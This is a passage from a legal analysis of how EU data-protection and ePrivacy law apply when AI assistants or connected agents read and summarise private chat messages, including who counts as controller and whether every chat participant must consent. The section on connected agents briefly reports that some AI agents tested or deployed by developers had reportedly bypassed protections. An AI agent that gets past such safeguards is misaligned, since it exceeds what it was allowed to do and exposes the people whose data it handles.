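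Whether the provider can read the messages also affects whether a transfer is necessary, which matters if the app relies on legitimate interest. WhatsApp and Apple now run large AI systems on sealed hardware, so a regulator will probably ask an app that sends readable chats to a provider why it can't do the same. A small app could answer that it can't afford to build such a system, but that is less convincing if it can rent one, and Telegram already invites other developers to use Cocoon. If a model on the phone works just as well, sending messages even to sealed hardware may be hard to justify.

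In the balance of interests, a well-built system removes most of the harm the provider could cause Ben. Nobody there reads about his appointment, and the provider stores no chat that it could train on or lose in a breach. But sealed hardware doesn't let him choose whether AI features use his messages. Meta says that WhatsApp users must also be able to keep messages out of those features, which a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy helps them do.

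The app still needs a legal basis under this design. It is a controller even if it never sees the text, because it decides that a model will process Ben's messages and for what purpose. In *Jehovan todistajat* (July 2018), the Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller without having access to the notes its members took on door-to-door visits. An app has a better argument for falling outside the GDPR if it only supplies software that Anna chooses to run on her own phone and gets nothing back.

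If a server produces the summary, whether or not the server is sealed, the app still has to justify it under Article 6, satisfy the ePrivacy Directive's separate rule on consent, and tell Ben which company's machines may process his messages.

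## Who is responsible: the app, the AI provider or the user

Only a controller needs its own legal basis for running Ben's messages through a model, and only a controller has to tell him about it. Each party can argue that another is the controller. The AI provider can say it merely acts on the app's behalf, the app can reply that the provider built the model and wrote the contract, and both can say that Anna pressed the button.

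### Who decides why and how

The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) explain how to identify the controller, the party that determines the purposes and means of processing. The Board asks why a specific operation is happening and who decided that it should. The companies' contract is useful evidence, and a regulator can follow it if there is no reason to doubt it, but the companies can't choose their roles by agreement.

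The purpose is always for the controller to decide. It can leave some of the means to a processor, but not what the EDPB calls the essential means:

- which data to process
- for how long
- who may have access to it
- whose data it is

A processor may choose the software, the detailed security measures and the hardware, such as the chips that run the model. But whoever decides that a prompt contains Ben's last 200 messages, or that a log of it is kept for 30 days, is making a controller's decision.

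A small app company can't negotiate much with a large AI provider, but this doesn't make the provider a controller. The Board gives the example of a cloud-storage company that offers a completely standardised service on a "take it or leave it" basis. The customer is still the controller because it decided to use the service for its own purposes, and the storage company is a processor as long as it stores the data only for its customers. But the provider can't later change the essential elements of the processing without the customer's approval. If an AI provider edited a web page to extend how long it keeps logs from 30 days to two years, it would be making a decision that belongs to the app company.

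Another of the Board's examples is a company whose "sole purpose and role" is to transmit emails. That company isn't normally the controller of the personal data inside them. The controller is normally the person who wrote the message. An app that only delivers Ben's message could therefore say that Ben is responsible for its content. This argument doesn't cover an app that also feeds the message to a model, because the app is then doing more than transmitting it.

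### Two rulings about Facebook

Two companies can also be joint controllers if they decide together why and how personal data is processed. The Court of Justice developed this idea in two cases where businesses that used Facebook's tools argued that Facebook alone was responsible for what the tools did.

The first business, Wirtschaftsakademie, was a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies lasting two years on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its visitors. The service was free and the terms weren't negotiable. In 2011 the data-protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate the page, because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company objected that it hadn't commissioned Facebook to process anything and had no influence over the data.

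In June 2018 the Court held that the company was jointly responsible with Facebook, and that using Facebook's platform didn't excuse it from its own duties. The Court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), explains that the company helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing by setting parameters, such as its target audience. The company could ask for figures on visitors' ages, occupations and buying habits, and so caused Facebook to process the data behind them.

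The other case, *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (July 2019), involved a feature more like an AI button in a chat. An online shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made every visitor's browser send personal data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. The shop never saw the data and couldn't influence what Facebook did with it.

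The Court still found that the shop was a joint controller, but only for collecting the data and transmitting it to Facebook. The shop helped determine the means because it installed the button knowing what the button did, and the data wouldn't have reached Facebook otherwise. It helped determine the purposes because the transfer served both companies, giving the shop free publicity and Facebook the data it wanted. Facebook alone decided what happened to the data next, so the shop wasn't a controller for those later operations.

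The German court had worried that a shop can't inform visitors about processing it doesn't understand, and that a duty to do so would effectively ban such buttons. Because the shop is responsible only for its own stage, it has to explain only the collection and the transfer, which answers much of this worry. The Court applied the old Data Protection Directive in both cases, but the EDPB considers the rulings valid under the GDPR, which defines a controller in the same way.

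An app that lets an AI provider train on chats in return for cheap or free summaries would be in much the same position as the shop. The app and the provider would share responsibility for collecting Ben's messages and handing them over, but the provider alone would be responsible for the training. The Court also said the shop's responsibility seemed even greater for visitors who had no Facebook account. By the same reasoning, an app might bear more responsibility toward Ben's sister, who may use neither the app nor the AI provider's products.

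A commercial benefit does not always make a company a controller. The EDPB says that a company which is simply paid for its services, and has no purpose of its own for the data, is a processor. In the announced Telegram deal, xAI was going to pay Telegram. If xAI only wanted subscribers, it would have a commercial interest in the partnership but not necessarily a purpose of its own for the messages. If it also wanted the messages, *Fashion ID* would apply almost directly.

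More recent rulings have gone further. In the 2023 case about the Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the Court held that two parties can be joint controllers without any formal arrangement. In *IAB Europe* (March 2024), an advertising association had designed a system that its members had to use to record users' consent choices. According to Belleflamme's summary, the association was a joint controller although it didn't process the data itself. But its responsibility didn't automatically extend to what its members later did with the data.

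### The roles at each stage

Under these rulings, one summary often involves several controllers. The table shows the likely controller at each stage and why, assuming that Anna uses her account privately.

| Stage | Anna calls the app's assistant | The app runs AI by default | Anna connects an outside agent | The model runs on the phone or in sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the messages | The app, because it designed the feature and decides what goes into the prompt | The app, even more clearly, because Anna hasn't asked for anything | Probably the agent company, because its product determines which chats the agent opens | Phone: often only Anna, who is exempt. Sealed hardware: the app, as with an ordinary server |
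| Sending them | The app, jointly with the AI provider if the provider also wants the messages for itself | The same | Probably the agent company, and perhaps the app if it built the connection | Phone: no messages leave it. Sealed hardware: the app, because it chose the destination |
| Inference | The app, with the AI provider as processor if it only follows instructions | The same | Probably the agent company, with any separate model supplier as its processor | Phone: as for collecting. Sealed hardware: the app, with the host of the machine usually a processor at most |
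| Logging | The app for logs that serve the app; the AI provider for logs it keeps to enforce its own policies | The same | The agent company, because it decides what to keep and for how long | Phone: nobody, unless the software sends logs back. Sealed hardware: the app, for logs made on its behalf |
| Training a general model | The AI provider; the app shares responsibility for handing over the messages if it allowed the training | The same | Whichever company trains the model | Whichever company trains, if any messages reach it |

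A bot from an outside developer belongs with the connected agents, even though Anna calls it from inside the chat. The developer decides what the bot does with the messages, and the app's operator may know nothing about it.

The EDPB warns that processing operations which look separate at the "micro-level" may form one set with a joint purpose. So two companies that had planned the whole arrangement together couldn't avoid joint responsibility by declaring that one only collects messages and the other only receives them.

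The inference row is the most open to dispute, because a processor must follow the controller's instructions and few app companies understand a large model well enough to instruct its maker. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discussed this problem in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. The consultation was about UK law, which isn't binding in the EU, but the UK's definitions of controller and processor are very similar to the EU's.

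The ICO says a developer and its customer are likely to be joint controllers in practice when the developer offers a "closed-access" model as a service, which the customer can use but can't inspect or change. The developer has already chosen the training data and the model's design, which partly determine what happens when the customer uses it. A customer that can't understand or influence these choices may be the sole controller on paper but unable to manage the risks. In the ICO's worked example, a developer that runs an adapted model for a customer is a processor if the customer has meaningful influence over how the model is used, and otherwise a joint controller. The developer would be a separate controller if it trained its base model on what people type.

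The EDPB's approach favours treating the provider as a processor, at least for a simple summary. Its list of essential means covers which messages are processed, for how long and who sees them. An app can control all of that without knowing how the model works, just as a storage company's customer doesn't need to understand its disks. The ICO's argument is more persuasive when the provider's design determines which messages the model gets. If the provider's system searches Anna's whole history and selects the messages it rates as relevant, the provider has considerable influence over an essential means. Even then, the provider could remain a processor if the app had understood and approved the search.

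### Anna's exemption

Anna also decides something when she chooses the chat and asks for the summary, and Article 4(7) does not require a controller to be a company. But the GDPR does not apply to processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). Without this exemption, Anna would need a legal basis to keep Ben's phone number.

Anna's exemption is narrow. The Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014) and to people who had published other people's data online for anyone to see (*Lindqvist*, 2003, and *Buivids*, 2019). So Anna is probably exempt if she summarises her chat with Ben and reads the summary herself or shows it to her husband. She is not exempt if she posts it publicly, or if Ben is a customer of her flower shop. A neighbourhood group with 400 members is harder to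 classify, particularly if she uses the chat to organise the group's political campaign.

The exemption for personal activities doesn't extend to the companies serving Anna. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for such activities. Supplying a tool doesn't by itself make a company a controller or processor, and one that sells Anna a program but never handles her data may be neither. But an AI company whose servers process Ben's messages is at least a processor, even if Anna's reasons are purely personal.

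### Can a company make its users responsible?

Chatbot companies could still try to argue that users are the controllers of whatever they type. Moerel and Storm, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, discuss this in *Data subjects as controllers*, beginning with a July 2024 paper by Hamburg's data-protection authority. The authority argued that language models don't store personal data, and concluded that the organisation using a model in a chatbot, rather than the model's provider, should answer people's requests about inputs and outputs.

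That works if the organisation is a bank or a hospital. But Moerel and Storm point out that if a consumer uses the chatbot directly, and therefore counts as the one deploying it, the consumer is usually exempt and the provider would be "off the hook". Nobody would then have to answer Ben, so calling users controllers is convenient for companies. This outcome comes from extending Hamburg's argument, and the authority did not propose it. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public can reasonably count as both the provider of the model and the one deploying it, which would close the gap.

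A group of EU regulators investigating ChatGPT said in the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, published by the EDPB in May 2024, that a company shouldn't transfer responsibility for compliance to users, for example through a clause in its terms. If it opens a chatbot to the public, it should assume that people will sooner or later type in personal data. If those inputs then become part of the model, "OpenAI remains responsible for complying with the GDPR" (quoted in Moerel and Storm). It can't defend itself by saying that it had prohibited such inputs.

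The taskforce based this on the principle of fairness in Article 5(1)(a). But fairness is a duty of controllers, so it can't by itself show that OpenAI is one. The taskforce's clearest example also concerns data that ends up in the model, which is much easier to attribute to OpenAI than a single answer. The report is also preliminary and, according to Privacy-Web's *Rapport EDPB over het werk van de ChatGPT taskforce* (2024), doesn't prejudge the national authorities' own investigations.

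The position still seems right. Moerel and Storm observe that Anna has no meaningful influence over a chatbot's purposes and means, except by deciding whether to use it. EU regulators faced the same problem with social networks, whose operators said users were responsible for what they posted. In 2009 the EDPB's predecessor answered that the networks were controllers because they provided the means for processing users' data and the basic services around it. Users who uploaded other people's data weren't controllers if the exemption covered their activity.

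If an app's terms require Anna to get Ben's permission before she uses the assistant, the app's operator might be able to enforce that requirement against her under the contract. But it can't tell Ben or a regulator that the terms make Anna responsible for his data.

### An agent that Anna connects herself

These rules are hardest to apply to an outside agent. The app didn't choose the agent and may have no contract with its maker. Anna chose it and decides what to ask it, so the agent company can seriously argue that she is the controller and the company is only her processor.

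Customers of a standardised storage service are controllers even if they had no say in its design. Anna's agent likewise works only at her request, which supports treating her as the controller and the agent company as her processor. But it would be strange if nobody needed a legal basis for reading years of Ben's messages. That would follow if Anna is exempt, because a processor relies on the controller's legal basis and an exempt controller needs none. The agent company would still have a processor's duties, such as keeping the data secure, but Ben would have no controller to complain about.

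The EDPB wants regulators to interpret "controller" broadly enough to avoid gaps like this. Its guidelines also contain an example that fits an agent better than the storage company does. A taxi firm offers companies an online platform for booking rides and receives passengers' names. Although the firm acts on a customer's request, it is a controller because it designed the platform for its own business and decides which data to collect and how long to keep it. Anna's question to her agent is much like a customer's taxi booking, and the agent company has likewise decided how the agent searches, what it stores and which companies process the text.

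The taxi comparison is imperfect because handling names is incidental to driving people to the airport, while reading messages is most of what an inbox agent does. The company's role therefore depends on how the product works. A company that keeps a long-term memory of Ben, or uses Anna's chats to improve its service, is a controller for at least that processing. The company has a better case for being only a processor if Anna can set which chats the agent may open and how long it keeps the text, and the company does nothing else with it. If she runs the agent and the model entirely on her own computer, there may be no company to regulate.

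Anna and the agent company might also be joint controllers, as the education company and Facebook were. If so, her exemption would remove her duties but not the agent company's.

Regulators seem to be focusing on the companies. Ireland's DPC obtained its commitments on training from companies that offer agents and similar tools, not from their users. In Britain, the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which had reportedly bypassed protections. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). An agent company couldn't deny responsibility for a search of Ben's chat on the grounds that its software, not an employee, decided to open it.

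The messaging app's responsibility depends on what it did to make the connection possible. If the agent reads Anna's screen or logs in as she would, the app has only delivered her messages. It still has to keep its service secure, but it hasn't decided that an AI should read anything. If the app publishes an interface that any program can use, it makes transfers easier but still doesn't decide on any particular transfer. *IAB Europe* does little to change this, because the association in that case designed its system for a specific kind of processing and made it compulsory for its members.

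An app that promotes one agent, or builds its own, is more like the shop in *Fashion ID*. Telegram's Dictator is harder to classify, because Telegram supplies the program while the user chooses the model and pays for it. If Dictator determines which messages go to that model, and Telegram offers the program to attract subscribers, Telegram could be a joint controller for collecting and sending those messages, even if it never receives a copy. Telegram can argue that it only supplies software, which Anna runs and configures herself. The Court hasn't decided a case like this, and either position is defensible.

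### Bystanders of smart glasses

The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, covers a situation close to Anna's. It deals with glasses that have cameras, microphones and often an AI assistant. The wearer is usually exempt when, for example, using them for private translation or sharing a photo with one friend. But the maker, or the company behind a connected AI service, may be a controller, alone or jointly with others.

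The Board says this applies in particular when an AI provider processes personal data to answer the wearer's question about the surroundings, for instance by analysing an image that shows other people. Such a company "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet its duties, including the duty to inform those other people. The Board asks wearers to tell people about the glasses, but the company remains responsible if they don't.

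Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports that the European Data Protection Board suggested brighter recording lights, sounds and phone alerts for smart glasses, because many people don't notice the current lights. The Board also thinks it is difficult to get bystanders' consent, and "particularly difficult to demonstrate" a legitimate interest in training AI on their data. Rijo notes that the Board's statement contains only preliminary reflections and doesn't name a manufacturer or bind any particular company.

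Ben resembles a bystander in the way that matters most for identifying the controller, because another person asks an AI service a question and the service processes Ben's data to answer it. If answering a question about a street can make the service a controller, answering one about a chat probably can too. This is the best support in any EDPB document for treating the maker of Anna's agent as a controller.

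The Board says only that AI providers "may" be controllers, depending on who decides, so its statement doesn't settle the case of a provider hired by the app. A provider that follows the app's instructions still fits the definition of a processor. For an assistant built into the app, the comparison therefore suggests that the app is mainly responsible, because it offers the service to Anna and can't leave it to her to tell Ben.

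The duty to inform also works differently in a chat. A stranger on the street has no account with the maker of the glasses, so the Board has to consider lights and sounds. The app can show Ben a line of text whenever Anna uses AI. This is harder for an agent company, which may be able to reach Ben only through Anna's account. It could have the agent post a notice in the chat, or ask the app to display one. A notice for every question would be irritating, but one notice when Anna connects the agent seems a modest requirement.

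Unlike a passer-by in the picture, Ben chose to write to Anna, which may count in the company's favour when it weighs its interests against his. But how Anna first got the data doesn't affect who the controller is, because the definition depends on who decides about the processing.

### What depends on the answer

Each controller needs a legal basis for its own part. In *Fashion ID*, the Court held that the shop and Facebook must each pursue a legitimate interest through the collection and transfer, so neither can rely solely on the other's. If they need consent, the shop has to obtain it, because a visit to its site triggers the transfer and a request from Facebook would come too late. In a chat, the app would have to obtain consent when its own button sends the messages. That consent would cover only the operations the app helps to decide, which don't include the provider's own training.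 Anna needs no legal basis while she is exempt.

The roles also determine who has to answer if Ben asks what happened to his messages or wants them deleted. A controller must deal with his request, and a processor helps the controller do so. Joint controllers must agree who does what and make the essence of that agreement available to Ben, but whatever it says, he can exercise his rights against either company (Article 26(3)). If the companies are separate controllers, he has to approach each one about its own processing. If Anna has connected an agent, the app may truthfully tell Ben that it sent nothing to an AI provider, and he may never learn which company to ask.

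Article 82 of the GDPR determines who owes compensation. Suppose the AI provider's logs leak and Ben's employer reads about his hospital appointment. A controller involved in the processing is liable for damage caused by an infringement, unless it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible for the event. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Where several companies are responsible for the same damage, Ben can claim the whole amount from any one of them, as Belleflamme notes for joint controllers, so he doesn't have to work out whether the app or the provider was more at fault. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them.

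Ben has less protection if the companies acted separately. If the provider trained on his messages as sole controller and its model later revealed the appointment, the app could cite *Fashion ID* and argue that it had no part in the training. Ben would then have to show that the app broke the law at its own stage, by handing over the messages without a legal basis or by choosing the provider carelessly. If Anna had connected the agent herself, he might have a claim only against the agent company. He could conceivably sue Anna too, but while she is exempt he would have to rely on another law, such as national privacy rules.

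## Whether everyone in the chat must agree

An app with a legal basis under the GDPR for sending Ben's messages to an AI provider may still break a second law, the ePrivacy Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2002/58/EC*, 2002). The directive requires every EU country to protect the confidentiality of communications. Article 5(1) requires national law to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" by anyone other than users, unless "the users concerned" consent. The main exceptions cover laws made for purposes such as fighting crime, and the technical storage needed to deliver a message, but no exception covers a feature just because it is useful.

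Under the directive, a user is any natural person who uses a public communications service. Anna and Ben are both users, but the app's operator and the AI provider are not. Ben's sister isn't part of the conversation, so Article 5(1) doesn't require her consent, although the GDPR still protects her address.

### How messengers came under the rule

The directive covers "electronic communications services", which for years mainly meant phone and internet companies. In June 2019 the Court of Justice held that Gmail wasn't such a service, because internet providers, not Google, were mainly responsible for carrying the signals. The same reasoning would have excluded most messaging apps.

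The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 telecoms directive, expanded the definition to include services that let people communicate without relying on public phone numbers. The ePrivacy Directive borrows its definition from telecoms law, so it did not need amending. Messaging and web-based email came under it on 21 December 2020, as EU legislators explain in the recitals reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026).

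The rule protects information exchanged between "a finite number of parties". That includes Anna's chat with Ben and a group chat of forty people, but generally not a post in a public channel that anyone can read.

### Why a GDPR legal basis may not be enough

Under Article 95 GDPR, the GDPR doesn't impose additional obligations on providers of public communications services in matters where the ePrivacy Directive already gives them specific obligations with the same objective, so the directive's rules apply there. The GDPR governs everything else, such as Ben's right to know who received his data.

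The app therefore can't use legitimate interest to avoid a consent requirement in the directive. The EDPB said in a March 2019 opinion on the two laws that where the directive requires consent, a company can't choose freely among the GDPR's six legal bases. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft of the Digital Omnibus, likewise stated that a company relying on legitimate interest for AI must still comply with other EU and national law.

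Consent has the same meaning in both laws, but the directive requires it from "the users concerned", whoever they are.

### Two readings of "the users concerned"

On the strict reading, both Anna and Ben must agree before the AI reads their chat, because "users" is plural and the chat concerns both of them. Two of the directive's other consent rules use the singular, which supports this reading. One lets a company use traffic data (such as who wrote to whom, and when) for certain extra services if "the subscriber or user to whom the data relate" consents. The other, a separate paragraph of Article 5 on information stored on people's devices, refers to "the subscriber or user concerned". The drafters could therefore have used the singular here if they wanted only one person's agreement. But this argument isn't decisive, because the rule on location data refers to "the users or subscribers"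 even though such data normally concerns one person at a time.

The rule's purpose also supports the strict reading. If either person could waive confidentiality alone, Ben's messages would stay confidential only as long as everyone he wrote to wanted them to.

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, took this position on a proposed successor to the directive. In its *Opinion 01/2017 on the Proposed Regulation for the ePrivacy Regulation (2002/58/EC)* (2017), it said the starting point should be a ban on processing the content of communications without the consent of both senders and recipients. It added that a sender doesn't validly consent just by emailing someone who has agreed to have their messages processed. By the same logic, Ben doesn't agree to AI summaries just by continuing to write to Anna.

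The strict reading, though, would prohibit far more than AI summaries. An email service has to process what other people wrote to Anna to make her inbox searchable, and so does a service that reads messages aloud to a blind user. These companies don't ask every sender first, and it's hard to believe that the directive's drafters wanted them to.

The lenient reading relies on the words "by persons other than users". Anna is a user, so Article 5(1) doesn't restrict what she does with a message she has received. She can read it to her husband or hire a translator. If she asks an AI to summarise it, the AI is her tool, and her consent covers the access its provider needs. This differs from the usual kind of interception because one of the two people in the conversation has invited the outsider in.

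A weakness in the comparison with a translator is that the app usually decides what goes into the prompt and which company receives it, which is why it is normally the controller under the GDPR. It would be awkward for the app to tell one regulator that it makes these decisions and another that it is merely Anna's tool. Both statements can be true, because a translator also makes decisions about her work while working for her client, but only as long as the app and the AI provider do only what Anna asked. A provider that trains on the chat is acting for itself, so it would need Ben's consent even on the lenient reading.

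An agent that Anna connects herself fits the lenient reading at least as well as the app's own assistant does, because she chose the company. Under the strict reading, both need everyone's consent, because the agent's maker isn't a user either. In a group of forty, the other thirty-nine people would have to agree before Anna's agent could look up when the group was meeting.

### Has the message already arrived?

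Supporters of the lenient reading can also argue that Article 5(1) stops applying once a message has reached Anna. According to the directive's recitals, the transmission of an email is complete as soon as the addressee collects it, typically from her provider's server. The recital is about when companies must erase traffic data, so it doesn't directly settle how long the content stays confidential. But the same reasoning applies fairly naturally to content, since a message can't be intercepted after it has been delivered.

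On this argument, it matters where the AI gets the text. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, Anna's phone holds a readable copy of Ben's message and sends it on. Ben's message has already reached Anna, so sending it to the app is a new communication from her. Article 5(3) of the directive sets a separate rule for information stored on her phone. Since a 2009 amendment, a company generally needs consent to access such information, but only from the person whose device it is. It doesn't need her consent if the access is strictly necessary for an online service she has explicitly requested.

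The argument is much weaker for an ordinary Telegram chat, where the server can look up its own copy. Article 5(1) prohibits storage as well as listening, and it exempts only the storage that delivery requires, so its protection can't simply end when Anna opens the message. If it did, a company could search every old conversation on its servers without infringing Article 5(1). The app can reply that Anna and Ben both accepted cloud storage when they chose the service. That is a fair reply about storage, but it doesn't show that they agreed to let the company's AI read their messages.

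Summaries of overnight messages are the clearest case. If Anna's phone is off when the server prepares her morning summary, the AI reads Ben's messages before they reach her, so on any view delivery hasn't ended.

### What the rules on scanning for child abuse suggest

EU legislators have already had to decide whether Article 5(1) allows software to read private messages. Some messaging and email companies were voluntarily scanning their services for child sexual abuse material. Until December 2020, only the GDPR governed this scanning. When the directive began to apply to the companies, legislators concluded that the companies could no longer rely on the GDPR alone and passed a temporary exemption, Regulation 2021/1232.

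The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament and the member states' governments failed in March to agree on an extension. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) had predicted a "legal vacuum". The governments approved a replacement on 23 July over Hungary's opposition, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The EU published it as Regulation 2026/1881 on 28 July, as Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) records. It applies until 3 April 2028, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026).

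Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) describes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal as exempt from the new law. Because the law permits companies to scan messages, the exemption means that this permission doesn't cover encrypted ones.

The exemption is good evidence that a company's software can infringe Article 5(1) even if no employee reads the messages, because otherwise the scanning companies wouldn't have needed it. The final text also limits exempt scanning of written messages to technology that detects only patterns suggesting abuse and is unable to "deduce the substance of the content" (Council of the European Union, 2026). An AI that summarises a chat has to deduce its substance. According to the recitals, the directive still applies in full to everything else these companies do, so the exemption doesn't cover AI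 features.

This matters most for features that an app runs by default. If the app summarizes a chat when neither person has asked it to, a company's software is reading the chat unrequested, as in the abuse scan. The strict reading requires consent from both people. The lenient reading doesn't help the app either, because the AI can't be acting for Anna if she never asked for anything, and leaving a default setting alone isn't consent. If she switches on a daily summary herself, she has made a standing request, and the lenient reading covers it until she switches it off. Telegram's automatic translation would also depend on whether the subscriber turned it on or it was on by default.

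The exemption is a weaker guide to a summary that Anna requests, because nobody asks for an abuse scan of their own chats, and the purpose of a scan is to report people to the authorities. A company that summarises chats in sealed hardware also never learns what the AI found, unlike one that scans for abuse. It is unsettled whether that difference takes the summary outside Article 5(1). A model that runs entirely on Anna's phone should be legally safe, because no other person or company gets access to anything.

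### The regulation that would have settled it

In January 2017, the European Commission tried to replace the directive with an ePrivacy Regulation. The proposal expressly prohibited anyone except the people using the service from "scanning" or otherwise processing communications, with exceptions. A provider could process content to give someone a specific service if the user or users concerned consented and the service could not be provided without that processing. For other purposes, all the users concerned had to consent, and the provider had to consult the data-protection authority first.

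The phrase "user or users" left some doubt about whether Anna's consent would be enough for a service that only she wanted. The Article 29 Working Party asked legislators to remove that doubt. It generally wanted everyone's consent, but it recommended an exception for services that one user explicitly requests for purely individual use, at home or at work. Its examples were search, text-to-speech, translation and "virtual assistants". Only that user would have to consent, and the provider couldn't use the data for anything else. Analytics, profiling, advertising and other uses for the provider's own benefit would still need everyone's consent.

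This is very close to the distinction between inference and training. The regulators wrote years before chatbots could summarise a group chat, but they would have allowed Anna's summary with her consent alone and required Ben's consent before the provider used his messages to improve its products.

The member states' governments accepted much the same division in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with EP* (2021). If one person requested a service for purely individual use, their consent would be enough, provided the processing didn't adversely affect someone else's fundamental rights and interests. Any other use of content that relied on consent would need it from all the users concerned. The condition about other people's rights would have given Ben some protection, but not a veto. It might have blocked an agent that builds a file on him, but probably not a summary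 of Saturday's plans.

The governments were less certain about what should happen after delivery. Their drafts excluded messages that the recipient processes after receiving them. But the Council of the European Union's March draft, *Regulation on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2020), moved third parties from that clause to a recital. It therefore remained debatable whether a company working for Anna would have had the same freedom as Anna.

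None of this became law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* (Foo, 2025) attributes the deadlock to disputes over cookies and the detection of child abuse material, not over assistants. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, now marks the file as withdrawn (*Procedure 2017/0003/COD*). The old directive and the national laws based on it therefore still apply (CMS, *ePrivacy newsletter February 2025*, 2025).

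Both sides can use this history. Supporters of the strict reading can argue that an exception would be unnecessary if the practice were already allowed. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that allowing virtual assistants on one person's consent "requires the introduction of an exemption", and legislators never introduced it. Supporters of the lenient reading can answer that the proposed ban was broader than the present one. Article 5(1) mentions interception and surveillance but not "processing", so a requested summary might have needed an exception under the proposed law even if it is legal under the present one.

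The second argument seems somewhat better for summaries that Anna requests. The drafts at least show that neither the regulators nor the governments thought confidentiality should let every correspondent veto the recipient's tools. But an app that acts on this view relies on an interpretation, whereas the abandoned regulation would have given it explicit permission.

### Germany's version

Article 5(1) works through national laws, and Germany's is strict as written. Section 3 of its law on data protection in telecommunications and digital services (the TDDDG) protects the content of communications and their circumstances, including who took part. Providers and those who help them may not learn more about either than they need to run the service and protect their systems. They may use what they learn for other purposes only if a statute allows it and expressly refers to telecommunications.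 Legitimate interest under the GDPR doesn't meet that condition, because Article 6(1)(f) doesn't mention telecommunications. Under section 206 of the Criminal Code, employees of a telecommunications company who disclose protected communications without authorisation risk up to five years in prison.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also considered when one person's agreement is enough. Its cases concern the constitutional right to telecommunications secrecy rather than section 3, but they involve the same problem.

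In 1992 the court considered phone companies that traced anonymous calls at the request of the people receiving them. It held that this interfered with the caller's secrecy, because one party to a call can't waive secrecy on behalf of the other. In 2002 it considered people who had let a third person listen to a call through a speaker. This didn't infringe telecommunications secrecy, because the right protects people against interference with the transmission, not against each other. (The court still found that using the listeners' testimony violated the speakers' separate right to decide who hears their words.)

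Two later cases made a similar distinction for stored messages. In 2006 the court held that telecommunications secrecy does not cover data on a person's own device after the transmission has ended. In 2009 it held that emails on a provider's server are still covered, even after the recipient has read them, because they remain under the provider's control.

These cases suggest a compromise between the two readings. If Anna's phone has already received a message and sends the AI a copy, she is like the person who switches on the speaker. If the app takes the message from its own server, it is more like the phone company tracing a call, and Anna's request may not be enough. The same summary could therefore need Ben's consent on Telegram but not on WhatsApp. This is slightly odd but sensible, because a company that stores millions of readable conversations has more power over them than any recipient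 does, and confidentiality rules exist largely to control that power.

Section 3 may not apply to an outside agent. It covers those who provide a telecommunications service or help to provide one, and a company that merely logs in to Anna's account arguably does neither.

### Who enforces the rule

The directive leaves remedies and penalties to national law, so the responsible authority differs between countries. In Germany it is mainly the federal data-protection commissioner, at least where personal data is involved, and prosecutors handle the criminal offence. Elsewhere it may be the data-protection authority, the telecoms regulator or both. According to the EDPB's 2019 opinion, a data-protection authority can enforce these rules only if national law gives it that power.

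Each country enforces its own law under the ePrivacy Directive, so the GDPR's system of lead authorities, such as Ireland's DPC, doesn't apply. France's CNIL fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020 under the national law based on Article 5(3), and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2022. An authority with power over Article 5(1) could similarly act against a messaging app without waiting for the DPC.

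No well-known decision by a regulator or court applies Article 5(1) to an AI assistant. The DPC's objection to training on private messages, the Belgian chatbot decision and noyb's complaint against Bumble all rest on the GDPR. This isn't surprising in the Belgian case, because people were writing to a chatbot and not to each other. But the DPC was discussing data that agents extract from messaging services, where Article 5(1) is an obvious rule to consider. A national court could ask the Court of Justice whether "the users concerned" includes Ben when Anna requests a summary, and the answer would bind courts throughout the EU.

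## Which later uses of a message are allowed

Even if an app has a legal basis for handling Ben's messages and any consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires, the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) GDPR restricts what it can use them for. A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The app received Ben's messages to deliver them, so whether each AI use is legal depends partly on how far it departs from delivery.

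The app's operator can have several purposes for collecting data, but it must decide on them by the time of collection and state them clearly. If it said from the start that it collects messages to deliver them and to summarise them on request, summarising is one of the original purposes and doesn't have to be compatible with delivery. Listing every imaginable use in advance achieves little, though, because each purpose needs its own legal basis under Article 6.

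If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the app's operator first collects readable text when Anna asks for a summary, so it has to compare any later use of that text with the narrow purpose of producing the summary.

### The five factors and the exceptions

If a new purpose differs from the original one, Article 6(4) tells the controller what to consider, "inter alia", when deciding whether the two are compatible:

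- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned
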